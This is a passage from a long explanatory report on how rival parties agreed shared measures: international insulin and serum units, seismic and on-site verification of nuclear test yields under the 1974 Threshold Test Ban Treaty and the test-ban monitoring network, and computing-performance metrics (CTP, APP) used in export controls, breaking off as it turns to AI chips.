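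By 1921 Madsen was director of the Danish institute and president of the League's Health Committee, and he proposed that countries work together on the problem. A conference that December brought together experts from both sides of the war, which Borowy credits to Madsen, who had good contacts in Germany and among the Allies. The conference chose Copenhagen as the new caretaker, probably in part because Denmark had been neutral. London later took on the standards for vitamins and hormones. By 1929, according to The Spectator (1929), the German standard for the drug salvarsan, from Frankfurt, had won international acceptance, and Washington held the standard for pituitary extract.

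### The insulin unit

Insulin raised the same problem within months of its discovery. In January 1922, doctors in Toronto gave a 14-year-old boy with diabetes an extract of cattle pancreas, and they could state the dose only as a volume. The researchers then found that insulin lowers rabbits' blood sugar and gives them convulsions. They defined a unit as the amount needed to lower a fasting rabbit's blood sugar to 2.5 millimoles per litre, according to lecture slides from AMHS in New Zealand.

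The result again depended on the animals. *Naissance d'une biopolitique des médicaments* (Sinding, 2007) describes how the University of Toronto's Insulin Committee tried to standardise the rabbits. Each rabbit had to weigh two kilograms and fast for 24 hours, and laboratories had to measure its blood sugar one and a half, three and five hours after the injection. The unit was also too big, because some patients needed only a fraction of it. The committee first decided to divide it by five but eventually settled on one third of the rabbit dose, according to a page in the University of Toronto's archives.

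In 1923 the committee discovered that Eli Lilly, the American company that made most of the insulin, had been wrongly dividing by four instead of five, which made its unit 25 per cent stronger than Toronto's. Lilly's research director, Henry Clowes, replied that the margin guarded against deterioration, that the two laboratories' tests gave different results anyway, and that doctors complained when insulin seemed weak but not when it seemed strong. The committee made Lilly correct the unit. It was in a good position to insist because the university held the patent and the committee's laboratory tested Lilly's batches. British producers then had to change their unit too, and Sinding notes that new bottling was expensive.

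Henry Dale, a physiologist at the National Institute for Medical Research in London, thought the Toronto system was chaotic and pressed for a dry reference like Ehrlich's. In July 1923 the League's standardisation committee met in Edinburgh, endorsed Toronto's definition and asked Dale's institute to prepare a stable powder, using insulin from five producers. In tests, the powder measured 8.4 to 8.8 units per milligram. The Toronto committee chose 8 and recommended it to a League conference in Geneva in 1925.

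That choice made the unit between 5 and 10 per cent larger than the rabbit tests implied. The difference mattered little, because everybody would now use the same powder. One unit was the activity of an eighth of a milligram of the powder, and rabbits were used only to compare other samples with it. Dale likened the powder to a currency that could carry the unit to every country, while each institution kept using the animal and method it trusted. Laboratories could agree on the unit without first agreeing on the best test.

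### How the ratio works

Relative potency is the strength of a new batch compared with the reference in the same test. Suppose two laboratories test a new batch of insulin against the reference powder, which has 8 units per milligram. Laboratory B's rabbits are twice as resistant to insulin as laboratory A's.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference needed for the agreed fall in blood sugar | 0.25 mg | 0.50 mg |
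| New batch needed for the same fall | 0.20 mg | 0.40 mg |
| Relative potency (first row divided by second) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Strength of the new batch | 10 units/mg | 10 units/mg |

Without the reference, each laboratory would have to use the rabbit definition, under which the dose that produces the fall contains three units. Laboratory A would report 3 ÷ 0.20 = 15 units per milligram, and laboratory B would report 3 ÷ 0.40 = 7.5. The ratio removes this disagreement because B's rabbits need twice as much of both preparations, so the factor of two cancels.

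An error that affects only one of the preparations does not cancel out. If the rabbits that received the new batch in laboratory B were by chance a little tougher than the others, they might need 0.44 milligrams. The relative potency would then be 1.14, and the laboratory would report about 9.1 units per milligram. Using more rabbits reduces this kind of error, but using a shared reference does not.

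A shared reference serum reduced the variation between laboratories in a modern study of a blood test for influenza antibodies, *Assay Harmonization and Use of Biological Standards To Improve the Reproducibility*. When each laboratory used only its own method, the variation ranged from 50 to 117 per cent across four virus strains. It fell to between 29 and 56 per cent when they corrected their results with a shared serum from people vaccinated against the same strains. Serum from people vaccinated against older strains helped less, ferret serum helped only a little, and sheep serum did not help.

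Even the best reference in the study left roughly half of the variation in place. The wartime gap between tetanus units was far larger but easier to remove, because it came mostly from countries using different units and not from the difficulty of the test.

### Replacing a reference that runs out

Laboratories use up a biological reference by testing with it, unlike the metre bar, which could stay in its vault. Before the reference runs out, several laboratories test it side by side with its replacement, and the replacement is assigned a value that keeps the unit the same size.

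In the 1930s, a purer insulin standard replaced the first powder. The Toronto committee gave the League 50 grams of insulin crystals, and several laboratories compared them with the old powder. Three scientists assessed the results, including Best, who describes the change in *The Prolongation of Insulin Action*. They recommended a value of 22 units per milligram, which they believed would leave the strength of the unit unchanged, and the League accepted it. The standard was replaced again in 1952 and 1958.

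The next came in the 1980s, when insulin makers had begun to produce human insulin. NIBSC's *WHO International Standard Insulin, Human* (2010) reports that 23 laboratories in 16 countries took part in the comparison, using tests on mice and rabbits. NIBSC is Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control. The combined estimate was 26.0 units per milligram, with 95 per cent limits of 25.5 and 26.4. As insulin became purer, a unit took up less and less material:

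| Reference | Mass that contains one unit |
|---|---|
| Powder, 1925 | 0.125 mg |
| Crystals, 1936 | 0.045 mg |
| Human insulin, 1980s | 0.0385 mg |

Each replacement can shift the unit slightly. In the 1980s, the limits were about 2 per cent either side of the estimate. If all four replacements since 1925 had independent errors of that size, the combined uncertainty would be about 4 per cent (2 × √4). That is tolerable because doctors adjust the drug's dose for each patient, but nobody can check the unit against the original powder once it has gone.

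The World Health Organization (WHO) took over the League's work in the late 1940s. Its Expert Committee on Biological Standardization, which dates from 1947, approves new references and includes scientists from regulators, research institutes and universities. WHO now has more than 500 references, according to *Conference report WHO informal consultation on the draft WHO Guideline*. Four custodian laboratories hold the stocks. Three are in the medicines regulators of Britain, Germany and the United States, and the fourth is at the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines. IABS's *50th Anniversary* (2024) notes that Copenhagen no longer takes part. NIBSC, part of the British regulator, says in *Standardisation* that it develops and distributes over 90 per cent of the references.

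### Why countries adopted the units

By 1937 thirty-one countries had officially adopted the League's units and standards. The samples were free, and a country could keep its own test methods. Importers had a particular reason to want a common unit, because a manufacturer could gain by overstating the strength of its product. *The Standardisation of Sera* (1921), an article in favour of state control in Britain, warned of growing imports of "insufficiently guaranteed substances". A government laboratory with a sample of the reference could buy a bottle of the product and check its strength.

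The United States never joined the League, but the US Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes American drug standards, sent delegates to the League's standardisation conferences from 1925. USP's *Vitamin Standardization and the International Pharmacopoeia* recounts that it later distributed the League's vitamin standards in the United States. A country evidently did not have to belong to the sponsoring organisation to adopt its standards. It also helped that the technical choices did little to favour one country's industry over another's, apart from the cost of changing labels and bottles.

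Not every laboratory used the references after they were officially adopted. In 1976 the president of the International Union of Immunological Societies complained in letters to medical journals that the references' value had not become "generally accepted", according to *Applying the science of measurement to biology*. After WHO set up a reference for COVID-19 antibodies during the pandemic, supporters of the reference published *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines*, an appeal to scientists to use it.

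### When the new product is a different kind of thing

A relative potency makes sense only if the new product and the reference act in the same way. Otherwise the ratio depends on what the laboratory measures and when. For example, the body absorbs protamine insulin, which Danish researchers developed in the 1930s, more slowly than ordinary insulin. Ordinary insulin therefore looks stronger shortly after an injection, but protamine insulin looks stronger many hours later, once the ordinary kind has worn off.

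Equal numbers of units of different insulin preparations could have different effects. Best reports an experiment in which four diabetic dogs received one injection a day, with the same number of units whether the insulin was ordinary or protamine. The dogs lost between 13 and 56 grams of sugar a day in their urine on ordinary insulin, but less than 6 grams on protamine insulin. Best also observed that the crude insulin of the early 1920s had acted for longer than the purified product and caused more reactions at the injection site, differences that the unit also did not measure.

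The 1958 insulin reference became outdated as drugs became purer. It was a mixture of fairly impure beef and pork insulin, and *World Health Organization International Standards for highly purified human, porcine and bovine* explains that it was unsuitable for testing highly purified insulin from a single species. WHO replaced it with separate references for human, pork and beef insulin.

Blood tests for insulin have a related problem, since a purified reference may not behave like the insulin in a patient's blood. When 14 laboratories checked a new reference for these tests, it behaved like patient samples in only eight of them, according to NIBSC's *WHO International Standard 2nd International Standard for insulin, human* (2019). The old reference behaved like them in seven. NIBSC therefore advises manufacturers to check the reference with their own method.

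Chemists can now measure pure insulin directly, without testing it on rabbits, so that reference has a value in milligrams, with one unit corresponding to 0.0347. Most biological medicines are still too complex to measure this way, so laboratories continue to compare them with a stored sample.

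## How did rival powers agree to measure nuclear tests they wanted to keep secret?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of their underground nuclear tests. Each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away, without seeing the bomb or the hole it went into. They could not send each other samples of the same material, as laboratories did to compare insulin. They wrote the treaty in five weeks but took sixteen years to bring it into force, after each had measured an explosion at the other's test site.

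### A limit that suited the weapons programmes

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union bans underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and both countries take a kiloton to be 10¹² calories. But only energy released promptly counts, and "prompt" had no generally accepted definition, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. The two countries might therefore have calculated slightly different yields for the same explosion.

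Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev wanted an agreement to sign at their Moscow summit in July 1974, because a larger deal on strategic weapons was not ready. The negotiators left the two leaders to set the limit on the size of nuclear tests. Roland Timerbaev, the deputy head of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that he expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. The American arms control agency had recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, raised the offer after learning overnight that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150.

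*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that distant seismic stations could readily have monitored any of the American figures for the limit, and that 150 kilotons was chosen because it interfered least with American weapons development. A limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since the Soviet Union had a remote test site in the Arctic, while large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas. The limit did not take effect until spring 1976, and both sides used the delay to test bigger warheads. Edward Ifft, the deputy American negotiator, counts at least 24 Soviet and 13 American tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976 (Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*).

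The Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and nobody could tell from a signal whether an explosion was meant for a canal or a warhead. A companion treaty of 1976 therefore counted any explosion inside a declared test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. Each peaceful explosion had the same 150-kiloton limit as a weapons test. Weapons designers could not predict yields exactly, so the two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year would not be violations.

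They also foresaw that each side would need to calibrate its instruments for the other's rock. The treaty's protocol required them to exchange the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area, but only after they had ratified the treaty. President Carter withdrew it from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban on testing and feared opponents would use the ratification vote to attach conditions that blocked such a ban. Under President Reagan, who opposed further limits, senators hesitated because they doubted the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The two countries therefore observed the limit from 1976 without exchanging the data that would have helped them check compliance.

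### From a seismogram to a yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves. The first to arrive, called P waves, squeeze and stretch the rock much as sound does air. Seismologists measure the largest swing on the recording, *A*, in nanometres, and the time that one cycle takes, *T*, in seconds. They then calculate the magnitude, *m*:

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *B*

The term *B* corrects for the distance between the station and the explosion. The scale is logarithmic, so doubling the swing adds about 0.3 to the magnitude. Seismologists average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield, *Y*, in kilotons, with a second formula:

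*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* in the formula for converting seismic magnitude to yield are estimated from past explosions with known yields. Magnitude is a proxy for yield, much as training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and the conversion is reliable only for sites similar to those where the data were collected. The American formula was based on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara.

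The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. American scientists had seen this effect long before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

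### One magnitude, two yields

Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote a published formula for each site:

- Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*
- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Suppose stations around the world record a Soviet test at magnitude 6.08. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.173, a yield of 149 kilotons, which is just inside the limit. The Nevada formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.667, a yield of 464 kilotons, which is about three times the limit.

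An analyst who has only the Nevada formula can subtract a correction from the magnitude first. This is called the bias correction, and its size decides whether the test looks legal:

| How the analyst treats a Soviet test of magnitude 6.08 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 464 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, after subtracting 0.2 | 263 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, after subtracting 0.4 | 149 kilotons |
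| Semipalatinsk formula | 149 kilotons |

The US government kept its own constants secret, so these are not its official estimates, but it did subtract too little. According to *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987), it adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk.

Even a well-calibrated formula leaves random error. American officials usually described the error in their estimates as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. With the right calibration, a government that alleged cheating whenever its estimate exceeded 150 kilotons would do so for half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons and 97.5 per cent of tests at 300. With a correction of 0.2, it would allege cheating for about 94 per cent of tests at 150 kilotons and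 nearly all tests at 300, so an accusation would be weak evidence of cheating. In the condition for deterrence given earlier, (*p* − *q*)*F* > 1, the gap between *p* and *q* would shrink from 0.475 to less than 0.06, and the penalty needed to deter cheating would rise from about 2 to about 18.

### The accusations

The US Air Force, which ran the American monitoring network, reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect. The Carter administration complained in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. It chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, so that it could be fairly sure of not missing a violation. From the early 1980s, the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

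The accusers distrusted the correction itself. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid challenging Moscow, and that it made tests once estimated at around 300 kilotons count as legal. The suspicion had some basis, since the government had changed its method after getting results it did not want. The largest Soviet tests also grew from about magnitude 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after 1976.

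But other seismic evidence supported a larger correction. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock deep under Nevada. When seismologists compared them with P waves at the two sites, the P waves from Nevada were too weak by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Evernden and Marsh estimated a correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk from P-wave travel times, which also depend on rock temperature. British seismologists, who allowed more fully for the difference in geology, estimated lower Soviet yields than the Americans did. According to Ifft, the two sides argued for years before accepting that the British estimates were closer.

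The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests came out above the limit when analysts measured them the same way. The office concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance.

Some Soviet tests may still have exceeded the limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the five largest Soviet tests in their sample. They thought the local rock or small errors in the formula might explain the high figure. *Yields of underground nuclear explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* gives a second formula, which converts magnitude 6.2 into 150 kilotons, while the Semipalatinsk formula above gives 215. Differences in how the seismologists calculated the magnitudes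 may explain some of that gap. Ifft, writing almost two decades after the last Soviet test, still did not know whether the Soviet Union had ever exceeded the limit.

Some officials treated this uncertainty as evidence of guilt. A Defense Department witness told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring above 600, so a country that cheated repeatedly could expect to be caught. In 1988 the head of the American arms control agency justified calling violations likely by saying that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

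van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether a test limit was verifiable were opposed to further limits. They were not neutral either. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned on nuclear testing, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study, so the two works are not independent. Still, their account of the bias matches that of other seismologists, and the administration offered Congress no technical evidence when a committee asked it to support its attack on the study.

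### Measuring beside the bomb

Reagan wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock.

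Laboratories could already measure yield to within about 10 per cent by analysing radioactive debris, but the debris could reveal how the weapon worked. CORRTEX let a visitor measure the yield without taking a sample. The administration called it a direct measurement and claimed that it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Critics pointed out that CORRTEX, like seismic methods, inferred yield from the movement of rock, and that an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could shift the result by 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic methods to reach the same accuracy once the Soviet site had been calibrated.

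CORRTEX also needs a hole and a cable in place before the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test. Shortly after leaving the Pentagon in 1988, a senior official wrote that some people in government liked it for that reason, because working on CORRTEX took time away from work on a complete ban.

The Soviet Union wanted a complete ban, at least officially. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests for 19 months from August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. In 1986 his government let the Natural Resources Defense Council put three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. In 1987 members of Congress proposed twelve more, to be run by the US Geological Survey, and the Soviet government seemed willing. The White House refused, though it also complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

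Gorbachev eventually accepted Reagan's plan to fix the verification of the 1974 treaty before negotiating further limits. Both governments sent specialists from their weapons laboratories to Geneva in 1987. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how they decided to settle the disagreement by experiment. Each country would let the other measure one of its explosions, and the scientists could then compare methods.

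The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to a *Washington Post* report, CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismologists, using the distant stations that American officials had called unreliable, got 140, which the Soviet news agency said was the planned yield. The State Department declared the test legal, and nobody seriously disputed that, since both CORRTEX readings were within 30 per cent of 140, an allowance for error that Soviet tests had not received.

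The second explosion, at Semipalatinsk, followed on 14 September. In a statement in the archives of the Reagan Library (1988), the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and that the Soviet Union should accept its routine use. The new protocols, which the two countries signed in June 1990, provided for both methods:

- Each country had to announce all its tests in advance.
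- For a test above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to the site.
- Above 50 kilotons, it could also measure the yield from a second hole.
- Each country could record specified tests at three seismic stations on the other's territory.

In February 1990 the American administration softened its annual report on Soviet compliance, replacing "likely" violations with a statement that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. The last Soviet test had taken place seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never got to use the measurement rights they had spent years demanding. Soviet inspectors measured two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992.

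The Soviet Union had also given the United States the yields of five past tests, as the treaty required. The American government refused to publish them, even though the Soviets had given permission, so outside seismologists had to rely on a list of yields in a Soviet journal. A distant Norwegian station had picked up only weak signals from four of the more recent explosions on the list, but its measurements agreed with the reported yields to within 30 per cent.

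### The Group of Scientific Experts

While the two powers argued about the 150-kiloton limit, a larger group of countries was working out how to monitor a complete ban. An expert meeting in Geneva in July 1973 had produced no definite result. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that experts would have to meet continuously, with a clear mandate from governments (Console, in *The GSE Story*). On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to consider how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. The group was to work out what stations and data centres a monitoring system needed, how they would exchange data and what the system would cost. Because it did not have to decide whether a test ban was a good idea, delegations that disagreed about this could take part more easily.

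The Group kept working after Reagan ended the talks on a complete ban that Carter had begun. It held its thirty-second formal session in the summer of 1991, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). It also ran three large technical tests:

| Start | Participation | What the stations sent | Where the data went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Mainly readings from seismograms, such as arrival times | Several international centres |
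| 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Readings and full recordings | Four international centres |
| 1995 | More than 200 facilities, including non-seismic ones | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request | One international centre, near Washington |

In the first test, analysts often had only another country's reading of a signal and could not check it against the recording. The second test added the recordings, but reconciling the results of four centres was slow. The Group switched to a single centre for the third test, which *GSETT 3* (1994) describes as a realistic trial of rapid data collection. The test began full operation on 1 January 1995, a year into the negotiations on a complete ban, so diplomats could watch a working version of the system they were discussing. North and Stead report that it ran until 20 February 2000, when the treaty organisation's own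 data centre in Vienna took over.

### The network and its unfinished treaty

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994. The Geneva conference could adopt a text only by consensus, and India blocked its adoption. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 (Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty* (2026)). The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, so nobody has to agree on an explosion's exact yield. Monitors only need to detect an explosion and show that it was nuclear.

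The treaty's monitoring system uses four kinds of station. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The planned system has 321 stations and 16 laboratories. By June 2025, 301 of the stations were in place and 292 were certified, according to the CTBTO (2025), the Vienna body preparing to implement the treaty. Later that year, 307 of the 337 facilities, including laboratories, were certified, according to *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, a release carried by Scoop.

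The system detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, and the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, has said it can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A country could try to muffle a smaller test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed in 1988 that this might make the signal 70 times weaker at low frequencies, though less so at high ones. Some tests will always be too small to detect, and governments have to judge whether tests of that size matter.

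The treaty itself was still not in force in September 2026, thirty years after it opened for signature. Tonga's ratification in July brought the number of parties to 179, but the treaty also needs every one of 44 named countries. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that are missing:

- The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified.
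- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023.

Until the treaty enters into force, the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site, but it still collects data and shares it with the countries that have signed. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring. In late 2025, both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of having tested already, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

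Countries have nevertheless adopted the treaty much further in practice than in law. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but it was close to completing its share of the monitoring stations in April 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026). The monitoring system is not the only reason for the drop in testing, since the largest powers had stopped testing or were about to stop when the treaty opened for signature.

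### Does political will have to come first?

Ifft thinks his negotiators wrote a treaty in five weeks because their leaders had told them what they wanted and set a deadline. When the leaders stopped wanting a treaty, better measurements made little difference. Evidence that the United States was overestimating Soviet yields was available in the early 1970s, but the American government accepted no correction until 1977, and that one was too small. Van der Vink and Paine argue that measurement was never the main obstacle, and that arguments about it gave opponents of a test ban a respectable way to delay one. Even the Group of Scientific Experts needed a mandate from governments before it could start work.

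The Group's history gives some support to the opposite view. It started work more than seventeen years before the negotiations that used its results, and it kept working when the United States had no interest in a complete ban. When politics changed, the diplomats had a tested design and experts from both sides who knew each other, and finished the treaty in under three years. Without the Group, they would have had to design a global network during the negotiations or later, when governments might have lost interest again.

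This is good evidence that technical work can shorten the time between a political decision and a working system, but much weaker evidence that it brings about the decision. Gorbachev and the US Congress started the moratoria of 1991 and 1992 as the Cold War ended, and nine governments have kept the treaty from entering into force even though its monitoring network works.

Ringdal (1996), the Group's scientific secretary, judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four monitoring methods and gave the Group much of the credit. He had a stake in that judgement, but the other three methods had no comparable group behind them and were less ready when the negotiators needed them. Seismologists also had a head start, because they had been exchanging earthquake records across borders long before the first nuclear test.

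## How did governments agree on a measure of computing power for export controls?

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to the Soviet bloc, which could have used them to design weapons or break codes. By the early 1990s, they were using a single number to rate how powerful a computer was. They later agreed on a replacement, and in 2022 the United States added another measure on its own for the chips that train AI models. The Soviet Union had helped write the limits on nuclear tests, but the United States and its allies decided how to rate computers without it.

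### Why the sellers needed one number

The allies coordinated their controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris made up of most NATO members, Japan and later Australia. Each member had a reason to undercut the others, because its firms could take orders that other members' firms refused. A shared list made undercutting easier to notice, but only if every member rated computers the same way.

Computers were hard to compare because one might have a single fast processor and another a hundred slow ones, and some worked with longer numbers than others. Exporters also had to know before shipping whether a sale needed a licence, and customs officers could not run a weapons simulation to find out. The allies therefore chose to measure theoretical peak performance, which anyone with the design documents could calculate without running the machine.

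The threshold had to be above the performance of computers that a buyer could get anywhere and below that of the computers that mattered most to weapons programmes. When the United States revised its controls in January 1996, it expected computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to be widely available within two years. It also judged that many strategic uses required at least 10,000 MTOPS. This left a narrow range for the threshold, and the lower end was rising quickly.

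### Composite Theoretical Performance

The first metric, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), starts with the number of operations a processor can do per second, in millions. The exporter multiplies this by a factor for word length, the number of binary digits (bits) in each number the processor handles:

word-length factor = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counts in full and a 32-bit operation counts as two-thirds. In a computer with several processors, the first counts in full and the others count for less, since they lose time communicating. For processors with separate memories and fast links, the 2nd to 32nd count at 75 per cent, the 33rd to 64th at 60 per cent, the 65th to 256th at 45 per cent and the rest at 30 per cent.

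A computer with 64 processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each has a total rating of 1,000 + (31 × 750) + (32 × 600), or 43,450 MTOPS. In late 2000, a computer with that rating needed an American licence for sale to Russia or China, although each processor alone was far below the limit.

CoCom members used CTP until the committee closed in March 1994. In February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the US Commerce Department's export office, raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500 and changed other levels to match recent CoCom decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, kept the metric. Its members, including Russia, agree on a control list by consensus, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale, whereas CoCom members could veto one another's exports.

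The table shows how often the American threshold changed, meaning the level above which a firm needed a licence to sell to a civilian buyer in a group of about 50 countries that included Russia, China, India and Israel. The first figure for 2000 comes from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), and the second from a rule the bureau issued under the same title that October.

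| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in six years. Wassenaar followed in December 2002, raising its own level from 28,000 to 190,000, and the United States took another year to put that change into its regulations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Congress had slowed the process by requiring the president to report to it 60 days before raising the level for these countries.

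Officials also forgot to update some thresholds. As late as 2006, one American control on sales to countries accused of supporting terrorism began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the power of an Intel 386, a chip from 1985.

### Why clusters defeated the first metric

By the late 1990s a buyer could build a supercomputer by connecting ordinary machines. No single shipment needed a licence, but the finished cluster could outperform computers that needed one. American rules barred exporters from using a licence exception if they knew that the buyer would use the goods to exceed the limit, but sellers of mass-market computers rarely know what their customers will do with them.

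Raising the threshold did not satisfy everyone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The computer industry argued that the controls only hurt American business and that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology. Critics of the increases thought the government had not explained what the higher thresholds meant for national security.

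The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the fullest account of what was wrong with CTP. The government cared most about vector computers, special-order machines whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. They were much better than clusters at some military calculations, but CTP rated the two about equally. CTP also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had become very good at because these operations are useful for video and sound. Including these operations could overstate a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two.

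People proposed alternatives from 1999 onward. The simplest was to count processors, and the most elaborate added the speed of memory and of the connections between processors. The Bureau objected that all of them raised problems of definition or needed more confidential data from manufacturers. A better measure of real performance would have been harder for an exporter to calculate and for another government to check.

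### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2004 the US Defense and Energy departments compared computers on benchmark tests and settled on a simpler formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). It counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, then adds up the results to get a total in weighted teraflops (WT).

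A vector computer with a peak of 2 trillion operations per second now scores 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 WT, while a cluster with the same peak scores 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 WT. With a threshold of 0.75 WT, only the vector computer needs a licence. The Bureau called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how ordinary machines performed relative to vector machines, so the formula included a judgement about which computers mattered.

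The United States proposed the threshold of 0.75 WT at a Wassenaar meeting in April 2005, and the members agreed to it that December. The United States changed its own regulations in April 2006. One reason the Bureau gave for the new level was that Chinese clusters of ordinary parts already ranked among the 500 fastest computers in the world. The new rule mostly relaxed controls, so other sellers had little reason to object. Their quick agreement to a rule designed by the country with the most at stake is therefore weaker support for Simmons than it seems.

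By then the controls affected very few sales. The Bureau expected applications for licences to export high-performance computers to fall by about 90 per cent, or six applications, over the next six months.

Wassenaar kept raising the level under APP, to 1.5 WT in 2009, 12.5 by the end of 2015, 29 by 2018 and later 70. American law followed these decisions after varying delays. Congress did not receive the president's report on the December 2009 increase until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The 2015 increase took nine months to become American law, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

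### Total Processing Performance

AI developers mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which take less time and memory, but APP doesn't count operations on them. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and 989 trillion 16-bit ones. Only the 64-bit operations count towards its APP, which is about 20 WT, less than Wassenaar's limit for a whole computer. Governments excluded operations on shorter numbers in 2006 because counting them made cheap chips look too powerful, but in 2022 the United States wanted to control those operations.

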